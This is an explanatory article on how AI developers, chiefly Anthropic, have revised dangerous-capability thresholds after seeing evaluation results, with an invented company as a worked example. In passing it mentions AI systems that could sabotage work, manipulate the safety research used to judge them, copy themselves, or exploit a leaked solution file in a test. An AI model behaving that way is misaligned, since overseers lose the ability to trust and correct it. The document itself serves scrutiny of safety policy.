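# AI evaluation thresholds revised after the results came in

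## What an evaluation threshold is and how one can be changed

An evaluation threshold is a cutoff that someone sets before testing an AI system to decide what the result will mean. If the system scores above it, a company may have to delay a release or guard the system more closely. Otherwise, work continues as usual. AI developers set these thresholds in their safety policies. The maintainers of public tests set them when they decide what counts as a correct answer, and a police force sets one when it decides how close a match a face-recognition system must report before an officer acts on it.

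A threshold is useful because people set it before they know which side of it the result will fall on. Yet developers, test maintainers and authorities have all moved thresholds after seeing results, and in both directions. Some of these changes fixed a broken test, while others mostly spared the people who made them an awkward decision. Telling the two apart requires looking carefully at what changed and when.

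### From a score to a decision

Alder, an invented company, publishes a rule about hacking on 1 March. Before releasing a model, Alder will test it on a task set of 50 small programs, each with a security flaw to find and exploit. The test conditions are a sealed-off computer, standard hacking tools, no human help and five attempts per program. A task counts as solved if any of the five attempts works, and the score is the share of tasks solved. Alder sets the threshold at 50 percent, or 25 tasks. If a model reaches the threshold, Alder will hold it back until the company has built a filter against requests for help with attacks and outside experts have tried and failed to get round that filter. On 10 June the newest model solves 28 tasks, or 56 percent, so the March rule requires Alder to delay the release.

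Alder cares whether its model could help someone do serious damage, and a score of 50 percent on 50 small programs measures that only indirectly. The forum post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* advises developers to leave a buffer when they set the score, in case testers fail to bring out everything the model can do. Alder might choose 50 percent, for example, because it thinks the model becomes dangerous at around 70.

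Besides the model, the score also depends on how testers draw the behaviour out, the scoring rule, the threat they have in mind and how they sample, as Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Changing any of these changes the score even when the model stays the same. A threshold therefore means little without the details of its test, and there are many ways to alter the outcome once a result is in.

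Real rules like Alder's appear in safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers link dangerous abilities to protections. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The core of such a policy is usually a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model dangerous without stronger protection, and the safeguards the developer requires once a model reaches it. Anthropic numbers its sets of safeguards as AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contained capability thresholds, and all twelve contained a provision for updating the policy.

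These policies began as voluntary promises. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds and comply with it, and the European Union's Code of Practice calls for its signatories to set measurable risk tiers. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit both, and the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

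Thresholds are also set on benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets anyone compare one model with another. A benchmark score usually only determines a model's place in a ranking, but developers also use benchmarks as safety tests, and these become less informative as models improve. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives the example of LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology released in July 2024. By September, an OpenAI model scored 75 percent on correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79 percent for human experts. A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them or rules anything out. Anthropic reported this about its most concrete task-based tests in August 2026, writing that they "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees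 AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

Alder's 50 percent threshold is useful only for ruling danger out, so a test of this kind is called a rule-out evaluation. A model that scores well below the threshold probably can't do much harm, but one that scores above it may or may not be dangerous, because solving 28 small programs is much easier than breaking into a bank. To show that a model is dangerous, Alder would need a harder test in which the model does the harmful thing or helps people do it.

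In May 2025, Anthropic published Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with a system card, a document reporting their test results. The card used both a rule-out and a rule-in threshold for two long virology tasks. A score below 50 percent counted towards ruling the danger out, a score above 80 percent counted towards ruling it in, and a score in between meant that more testing was needed. Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one task, above the rule-in threshold, and 72 percent on the other, in the range that required more testing.

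The same document reports a trial with people that measured uplift, which is what a model adds to the tools an attacker already has. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* says dangerous-capability tests should measure uplift. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources averaged 25 percent on the graders' scale, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had put acceptable risk at 2.8 times or less and significant added risk at 5 times or more. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but the company judged the result too close to rule the danger out and released the model under the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. That seems sensible, given the small groups and a margin of 13 points either way on each average. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3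 protections* kept open the option of removing the safeguards if the company later concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

A model can also move from one status to the other. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. One way to meet that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported on 1 September that the model did meet it.

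Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability is harder than showing that it has one, and may be impossible when the dangerous behaviour is rare. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, observe that current practice readily shows that a model can do something but rarely shows, with statistical rigour, that it cannot. Kaur quantifies the difficulty. If a dangerous model gives a harmful answer once in 100 prompts, 299 prompts without one are enough to keep the chance of wrongly clearing it below five percent. But if the dangerous model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable model does so half as often, the dangerous model will give none over 520 prompts about 59 percent of the time, and the acceptable one about 77 percent of the time. A clean record then lowers the odds that the model is dangerous by only about 23 percent,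 which is very weak evidence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint research agenda by AI scientists, also concludes that current tests do not suffice to rule out a given harmful capability.

It matters a great deal which of the two standards a policy uses. A company that must act whenever it cannot rule out a danger will act often, and sometimes needlessly. If it changes the rule so that it must act only when a danger has been ruled in, it greatly loosens its own requirement without any change in the scores.

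### Five things that can change after a result

Alder is unhappy with its 56 percent result and could change the definition of the threshold. Raising the line from 50 to 60 percent would put its score of 28 tasks on the safe side but halve the buffer. Alder could also keep the number and reword the danger, from "can exploit flaws in ordinary software" to "can exploit flaws in well-defended software". Rewording is harder for outsiders to judge, because real capability thresholds rely on words such as "significant" and "meaningful". The *Issue Brief* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that companies must use their own judgement about how much help counts as significant. It also describes how a threshold can move without anyone editing it. If the policy compares a model with whatever other tools exist today, each new model may seem to add little,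 since the other tools keep improving too. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this by comparing with the tools of a fixed year, 2021 for OpenAI and 2023 for Anthropic.

Alder could keep the threshold at 50 percent and change what it must do now that the model has exceeded it. It could require the filter to be ready within 90 days after release, or decide to wait only if its competitors also wait.

A less visible way is to reinterpret when the rule applies. The March rule covers "new models", and Alder decides that the June model is an update of last year's. Or Alder gives 300 paying customers access to the model and says this is a trial, not a release. The policy's text stays the same, so comparing the March and June versions reveals no change.

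A developer can also change the test. Alder replaces the 50 programs with 50 harder ones, of which the same model solves 11, or 22 percent, and keeps the threshold at 50 percent. There can be excellent reasons for new tasks, above all saturation of the old ones. But solving half of the hard programs is much harder than solving half of the easy ones, so keeping the old number raises the threshold too. Changing the test conditions, for instance by taking the hacking tools away, also counts as changing the test, as does removing faulty questions.

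Last, Alder can keep every task and every attempt and change the scoring rule. If only the first of the five attempts counts, the model has solved 19 programs, or 38 percent. A developer can make such a change honestly. Between two rounds of the bioweapons trial, the consultancy Deloitte updated its scheme for grading the plans. Anthropic reported an older model's uplift under the new scheme, 1.53 times, next to the new models' results, so readers could compare them directly. Alder would do the equivalent by publishing 56 and 38 percent side by side.

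A revision is a loosening if it makes it easier for a given result to pass or to have no consequences, and a tightening if it makes that harder. Applying the old and new rules to the same result shows which it is. If Alder's model had solved 22 programs and the company had then lowered the line to 40 percent because the testers disliked what they saw, the release would have waited, whereas the March rule would have let it go ahead. That would be a tightening, but it would still be a change after the fact, just like the move to 60. When the test itself is new, the comparison works only if someone runs the same model on both versions, or at least explains how the scores relate.

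### Showing that a line moved after the result

A revision is post hoc if the people who made it already knew the relevant result. Showing this requires a dated public rule, a dated result, a dated change, and evidence that those who made the change knew the result or could have known it. For Alder, that would be the rule of 1 March, the score of 10 June, the new version of 24 June, and evidence that whoever approved the new version had access to the score. If a draft from May already contained the new wording, this evidence would no longer show a post-hoc revision, even though the new version was published after the score.

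Rules and changes to them are mostly easy to date. Anthropic (2026) publishes a list of its policy versions with the date each took effect and, for most, a marked-up comparison with the previous version. There have been nine versions, from September 2023 to the current version 3.4 of 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025 on its first page.

The public record usually doesn't show when a developer got its results. A developer may test a model for weeks before anyone outside hears of it, and some models are never released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition of its periodic assessment of the danger from its models, also covers unreleased ones. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), says that its coverage ends on 15 July. That date alone doesn't show whether a result came before or after version 3.4 took effect a week earlier.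 In 2026 the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, was still pressing Anthropic to say what period and which models its review of 141,006 test runs covered. OpenAI's announcement about Astra is a rare exception, because it refers to tests "over the past few days" and a conclusion reached "last night". Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the framework, so outsiders can put the rule, the result and the plan to change the rule in order almost to the day. Because of gaps like Anthropic's, it is enough here that people "could have known" a result. Requiring proof that they did know would exclude most of what happens inside companies.

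Some rules give outsiders little or nothing to compare. Anthropic withholds certain thresholds and results on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons because they are sensitive, so those thresholds could change without the public knowing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also concedes that the company cannot yet specify in great detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. That is candid and probably right, given how quickly tests become outdated, but it makes a switch of tests harder to detect than it was under the first version of the policy, which named placeholder tasks for testing autonomy. After replacing those tasks, Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that the old policy could be read as requiring it to update the policy's text as well.

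Even a complete set of dates doesn't show why a change was made. Suppose that Alder's staff, surprised by the 56 percent, look through the transcripts and find that seven of the programs came with the solution in a stray file, which the model had read. They remove those seven tasks, all of which the model had "solved", leaving 21 solved out of 43. That is 49 percent, so the release can go ahead. The correction is sound, and any competent tester would have made it. But choices made with the score in view tend to favour the score one wants, and Alder had not preregistered, that is, published beforehand, how it would treat faulty tasks. The dates show that Alder knew the result when it removed the seven tasks, but not whether it would have looked for stray files if the model had scored 30 percent.

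## How Anthropic redefined its capability thresholds

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since 2023, and six of those revisions changed what counts as a dangerous ability. The other two were version 2.2, which narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop, and version 3.2, which dealt with outside review. Most of the rewording concerns AI that does AI research. A model that helps build its successors faster could make every other danger arrive sooner, perhaps faster than the company can test for it. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, four months after it last changed the definition.

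### From trigger to checkpoint

The first version of the policy treated "autonomous replication and adaptation", a model's ability to keep itself running, copy itself to other computers and find money or computing power without human help, as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Version 2.0, of 15 October 2024, turned the trigger into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but would no longer have to apply them. Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that it had picked this ability to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It had since come to believe that the ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not require ASL-3 safeguards.

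The change loosened the rule, since a model that can barely copy itself required ASL-3 under the old version but requires only further study under the new one. This may well have been correct, because a model that can rent a server and install itself there can't necessarily do much damage from it. But Anthropic stated its conclusion in the changelog without giving the argument for it, and it already knew how its models had done on autonomy tests under the old rule.

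Version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. Anthropic reasoned that such models could cause rapid and unpredictable progress, outpacing its ability to evaluate them, and that they might be an early sign of automated research in other fields. The addition tightened the policy because a model that was good at research could now cross a threshold even if it was poor at sustaining itself.

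Anthropic also changed how far a model had to stay from any threshold. The first version asked for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power spent on training with the efficiency of the training methods. In a review of its first year, Anthropic found that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It replaced the number with a requirement for informal estimates. It had also finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. In both cases, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed a requirement and then relaxed it. It is hard to fault the company for giving up a buffer that nobody could measure, although it could have kept a large and crude one instead.

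Anthropic replaced the fixed tests and the numerical buffer with a requirement to make an affirmative case that each model was "sufficiently far" from the thresholds. This rule-out standard became hard to meet within about a year.

### The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons

Version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Version 3.3, of 26 May 2026, redefined the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in far more concrete terms. A model now crosses it by enabling a team with millions of dollars, and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities, to design and deploy from start to finish a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The team must be one that would have had to recruit one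 of a few hundred world-leading specialists if it had only the best AI of 2023.

The new threshold is harder to reach than the March 2025 version in one respect and easier in another. It is harder because the model must now "functionally substitute" for a scarce expert. A model that halves a team's work has arguably given substantial help, but it doesn't cross the threshold if the team still needs the expert. It is easier because the users in the definition are now a well-funded team rather than a state programme, and a weaker team needs less help before a model makes the difference. Whether the new threshold is easier or harder for a given model to reach depends on that model's strengths.

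Anthropic says only that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". That is plausible, since testers can look for a missing specialist but not for "substantial" help. Anthropic returned to the change in its August risk report, which has separate sections on the weapons threshold and the research threshold. Because the company withholds some of the relevant results, nobody outside it can apply both wordings to the same model and see whether the answer changes.

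### The research threshold loses its lower step

The other main change in version 2.1 was to split the research threshold in two. The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, covered a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The upper one covered a model that could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. Anthropic did this to clarify which abilities would need safeguards beyond ASL-3, and it described those safeguards in more detail. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it had models at that level, because abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Instead, it would reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

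By 10 February 2026, Anthropic was finding the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, hard to apply. It determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It had noted the same difficulty with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. If a model crossed the threshold, the company would have to set out the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own, and how it had dealt with them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised when it released Opus 4.5.

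Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later, on 24 February, and removed the entry-level threshold. The policy's current table does not include it, and none of the later changes listed in the changelog removed it. The remaining threshold covers AI that fully automates, or dramatically accelerates, the work of large teams of top researchers.

Anthropic removed this threshold just as it was finding it hard to say that its models were below it. It must have been drafting such a large rewrite well before 10 February, but it also knew of the difficulty well before then. In the policy's introduction, Anthropic explains the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers set the pace if a careful one pauses while others carry on. That argument supports its decision, in the same rewrite, to stop promising that it would apply safeguards whatever its competitors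 did, but it doesn't support removing an early warning.

The current policy still addresses the concern behind the lower threshold, but in another form. It has a threshold for AI systems that are trusted with sensitive access and are capable enough of acting on their own and of subterfuge that they could plausibly carry out sabotage. Anthropic says it will describe this risk in its regular reports. For research, however, the policy no longer has a threshold between ordinary assistance and dramatic acceleration. Anthropic writes in the policy that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with lighter requirements.

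METR (2026) identified the same gap in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but rejected Anthropic's argument for it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small, too coarse and poorly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". More important for the definition, METR objected that the argument overlooked a substantial speed-up of AI research before full automation. METR based its agreement instead on its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports of it automating any key field. METR also published an updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to match corrections it expected Anthropic to make, but advised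 readers to use the original.

### What has to double

Version 3.0 described dramatic acceleration as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean either doubling the overall rate at which models improve or doubling how much each researcher gets done. In version 3.1, dated 2 April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of improvement.

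The two are much further apart than their wording suggests. The policy's worked example starts from a baseline year in which training compute triples and training methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. These gains multiply, so two such years bring 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth. Doubling the rate of progress therefore means achieving about 81-fold growth in one year, not 18-fold. If compute still only triples, the methods have to become 27 times as efficient (3 × 27 = 81), which would ordinarily take three years.

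In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) roughly estimates that the researchers would have to work around ten times as fast to manage that, with a lot of uncertainty. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. The estimate assumes that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and in a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour. With the same computers, doubling output therefore takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour.

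The reading that Anthropic ruled out required researchers' output to double, while the one it kept may require something closer to a tenfold increase. By the summer, the choice of reading may have determined whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In a METR research note dated 8 July, Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code was as good as the old, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher. Others at METR disagree with the modelling, and lines of code are a poor measure of research. But if Kwa is right, Anthropic had already passed the threshold on the productivity reading, which it had ruled out.

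Anthropic wrote on its policy page that the update did not significantly change the substance. In the changelog, it called the update mostly clarification but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the research threshold, to better reflect its underlying intent. The original phrase fits the reading Anthropic kept, since it referred to years of progress and not to anyone's productivity, but the clarification removed the reading under which the threshold was much easier to reach.

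The full test now has two routes. Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Or it meets the threshold through dramatic acceleration, for which all of the following must hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
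- The rate is also double the fastest that Anthropic has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

### What the July revision changed

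Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Its main purpose was to settle what happens when AI helps a great deal but overall progress does not speed up.

Suppose that Alder, the invented company with the hacking test, adopts Anthropic's rule and measures progress in points on an index of many benchmarks. Before AI did much of the research, Alder's fastest sustained rate was 15 points a year. The easy ideas have since run out, and Alder estimates that without AI it would now gain only 8 points a year. With AI it gains 16, which is double that estimate but only 1.07 times the old record. Version 3.4 would require at least 30 points a year, double the old record, so Alder has not met the threshold.

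It is less clear whether Alder would have met the threshold in version 3.1. Anthropic describes that threshold as AI "doubling the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities", but doesn't specify the baseline. If the baseline is the rate without AI's contribution, Alder has met the threshold, because AI took it from 8 points to 16. If the baseline is past progress, as the 2018–2024 wording of version 3.0 suggests, Alder falls far short. In the July changelog, Anthropic presented this case as a question that had come up in discussion, so people who knew the policy well evidently thought version 3.1 left it unresolved. Version 3.4 therefore loosened the threshold under the first reading but only clarified it under the second.

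Anthropic defends its answer by arguing that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which better AI produces still better AI at a growing pace. At Alder, the help from AI only makes up for the ideas running out. If both trends continue, Alder will keep gaining about 16 points a year rather than speeding up. This argument seems right, but it doesn't address one of the other dangers Anthropic lists at this threshold, which is that AI systems may by then be doing much of the research used to judge whether they are safe, and may be able to manipulate it. That danger depends on how much of the work AI does, so it can be just as serious at a company like Alder, where the total pace is flat but AI is behind half of the progress.

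The choice of comparison also matters when progress is speeding up. If Alder's record is 15 points, its estimate without AI is 12, and its actual rate is 25, then it is progressing at 2.08 times the estimate but only 1.67 times the record. A company could therefore be accelerating strongly, at twice the rate it would reach without AI, and still not meet the threshold. The comparison with the estimate is useful in the opposite situation. If Alder buys enough computers to gain 20 points a year without AI, and it actually gains 32, it has more than doubled its record, but mostly by spending money.

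### From "less than a factor of 2" to "met"

Within weeks, Anthropic used the new definition in its risk report and in its plans to sell shares to the public. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus for investors, on 26 October and amended it twice. Zinner (2026) compared the three versions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
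|---|---|
| 8 July | Version 3.4 takes effect, with the revised research threshold |
| 15 July | Cut-off date for the models and activities that the August risk report covers |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report and puts the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | In the first amendment, Anthropic writes that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR calculates 1.97 from the private report and considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July |
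| 9 November | Anthropic judges that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold, with some uncertainty |
| 10 November | In the second amendment, Anthropic announces that it has met the threshold, based on what it expects |

In the August report, Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post based on a reading of all 186 pages, found noticeably less conviction behind that rating than before. The public version left out how close the figures were. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

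METR read the private version and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the figures behind one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR is right, because the threshold is exactly two and a reader of the published phrase could as easily have imagined 1.3. The phrase was still true, and it was defensible as a best guess, given that Anthropic suspected an overestimate. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

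What should follow from "plausible, but probably not" depends on the burden of proof, which the policy had also changed. Under version 2.0, Anthropic needed an affirmative case that its models were sufficiently far from a threshold. Under the current text, the research threshold is met "if we determine" that one of the two routes applies, which is a rule-in standard. In August 2026 the threshold was left unmet by a central estimate just under it, with a plausible chance of being over it, which could hardly have passed as "sufficiently far" in 2024. The change in the burden of proof may matter more than anything in the July wording. The current text does lean towards caution in two places, since an expected doubling is enough and AI's part in it need only be plausible.

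### How well anyone can measure a doubling

METR also carried out a much larger study, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, a small team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined survey data, computing power, staff numbers and internal benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

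The estimate is imprecise. In METR's main analysis, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa notes that other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 and mostly fit the data about as well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by either 1.3 or 3.

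The team confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the speed-up by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. In informal Slack polls, they reported an average personal speed-up of about 12 times from the best internal model. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, though the average is close to the tenfold boost that Cotra thinks a doubling would need.

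From this study Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, because the rate of progress had doubled, AI was plausibly the main reason, and the policy requires little else. The argument is strong on the causes but weaker on the baseline. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy requires double the fastest rate Anthropic sustained without much help from AI. METR warned that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. If Anthropic had an earlier, faster stretch over three generations of models, a doubling since 2025 would not meet the threshold. Cotra's conclusion concerns the autumn, so it does not contradict the researchers who thought the company was probably still below the threshold in July.

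In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was unsurprised by the doubling and more alarmed that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Using a naive extrapolation, Mowshowitz estimates that full recursive self-improvement (RSI) could be less than a year away. If that is even roughly right, whether Anthropic was at 1.97 or 2.03 in July matters much less than the trend. A threshold of exactly two still invites that argument, and the measurements are too imprecise to settle it.

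### Meeting the threshold by expectation

In its amendment of 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It had not observed a doubling from its current models. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner sees no contradiction, since the card is about one model and the amendment is about where the company's research is heading.

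Anthropic has good reason to act on expectations. Benchmarks show a faster trend only after the research behind it has been done, and Anthropic conceded in the filing that much of its evidence comes from such lagging indicators. A company that waits for proof will make its safety decisions too late. The determination also counts against the most cynical view of the July revision, that Anthropic rewrote the threshold to stay below it. If that had been the aim, Anthropic could have kept reporting that no current model had crossed the threshold, but it applied the word "expect" to its own disadvantage.

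The timing also allows less flattering explanations. Anthropic made the announcement five days after METR published its findings, in a document for investors, where a company can be sued for leaving out a known risk. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the filing, Anthropic does not name the future models it is counting on or give a size or date for the speed-up. It also did not allow METR to publish some material, including Anthropic's forecasts, so outsiders know the determination but very little of the evidence for it.

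It is also unclear what obligations follow from the determination. Under the policy, Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that the company concludes has crossed the research threshold. But dramatic acceleration describes the pace of progress across a series of models. If the company has met the threshold because of models it has yet to build, and its newest released model has not met it, perhaps no existing model is "highly capable". Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

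Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, replied to METR's study on X. According to the Associated Press, as cited by Brinsa, he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. METR did not endorse this reasoning. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, and they warned that readers had to rely on their judgement far more than readers should. Brinsa objects to the delay as much as the secrecy, because when models help build their successors, the months between an internal advance and its disclosure are when outsiders could still respond.

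Anthropic's defence is partly convincing. If AI-driven research is dangerous, publishing a recipe for it is dangerous too, and would speed up the race Anthropic warns against. The defence is weaker for the overall figure, because replacing "less than a factor of 2" with "about 2" would hardly have helped competitors.

### Who knew which figures in July

The dates are consistent with a post-hoc revision but don't prove one. Anthropic changed the research threshold on 8 July, and the report with an estimate just below two describes the company as of 15 July. An acceleration that built up over months can't have appeared in that week, so much of the underlying data must have existed when the new wording took effect. By then Anthropic was also measuring AI's effect on its own work, since Kwa's note of 8 July drew on the company's code figures for the second quarter.

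Under the policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes to the thresholds and give final approval to each risk report. The board approves the threshold changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. So whoever held the two officers' posts in the summer of 2026 proposed the revised threshold and, within about five weeks, signed off on the result it applied to.

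However, Anthropic may have misread the data it had. In the first version of the prospectus, it warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. Zinner quotes the new wording, "in the past not identified", which doesn't say when. If the acceleration happened in the first half of 2026, the people who rewrote the threshold may not have known how close the company was to it.

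The facts that would settle the matter are not public. Anthropic has not disclosed when it first calculated the indicator behind METR's 1.97, or whether the officers and the board had seen a draft of the estimate before they approved version 3.4. It has not published the drafts of the July wording or named the people who raised the "further issues" it cites as the reason for the change. It also has not released the fastest past rate, the rate it would expect without AI, or the rate it observed. With those three rates, anyone could repeat the Alder calculation for Anthropic and see whether the July revision affected the August finding.

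## Changing what happens when a threshold is crossed

A developer can leave a threshold where it is and change what follows from reaching it. When its model crosses the threshold, Alder has to wait until outside experts have tried and failed to get around its filter. It could weaken this requirement by excluding experts who have worked on the filter, since they know its weak points and would probably succeed. It could also add to the requirement, for instance by monitoring how its own staff use the model in the meantime. Either way, the model still crosses the threshold, so a reader who checks only the thresholds won't notice the change.

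Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed what they must do when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic mostly reduced its obligations. OpenAI reduced its obligations in 2025 but added to them in the summer of 2026, after a model reached the top level of its framework.

### The employees that ASL-3 security no longer has to stop

Under ASL-3, Anthropic has to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model on their own computers, without Anthropic's filters or monitoring. Before May 2025, the policy required the company to be "highly protected" against thieves including criminal hackers, corporate spies and "internal employees". It already made an exception for insiders working for a hostile government.

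Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 14 May 2025, added an exception for "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic applied the term to employees with access to "systems that process model weights", a broader group than the few unusually skilled people it suggests. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard.

Anthropic called the change minor and defended it separately for each of the two thresholds that then required ASL-3 security. One covered models that could help amateurs make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic argued that theft of the model contributes little to that risk. The other covered models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and Anthropic argued that the danger did not depend on theft.

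Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected on X the day after the release that the change might not be minor, because nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees had the access in question. If it includes any access to the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, the exception could cover a large share of the technical staff. It could also weaken the protection against outsiders still on the list. Criminal gangs often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that cannot stop its own employees may not be able to stop a gang that has hacked one of them.

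Greenblatt was more sympathetic to Anthropic's argument about weapons than to the one about research. Even so, someone might steal a model for other reasons, and it could then spread to people who want a weapon. The difficulty with the research argument is that ASL-3 security has to cover everything from a model that can replace a junior researcher to one just short of dramatically accelerating the whole field. A model near the top of that range would be extremely useful to a less careful developer or a hostile state, so it is hard to see why its theft would not matter.

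Security against insiders is burdensome, which is the best argument for Anthropic's decision. Participants in the discussion of Greenblatt's objection said it can mean having a second, randomly chosen person inspect all the code a researcher wants to run on the weights, or keeping offices and data centres off the internet. Anthropic also had some protection against insiders. When it announced the ASL-3 protections, it described more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Those limits slow down an employee as much as a hacker. But such controls make the exception harder to explain, because if they were good enough against insiders, Anthropic had no need to exclude insiders.

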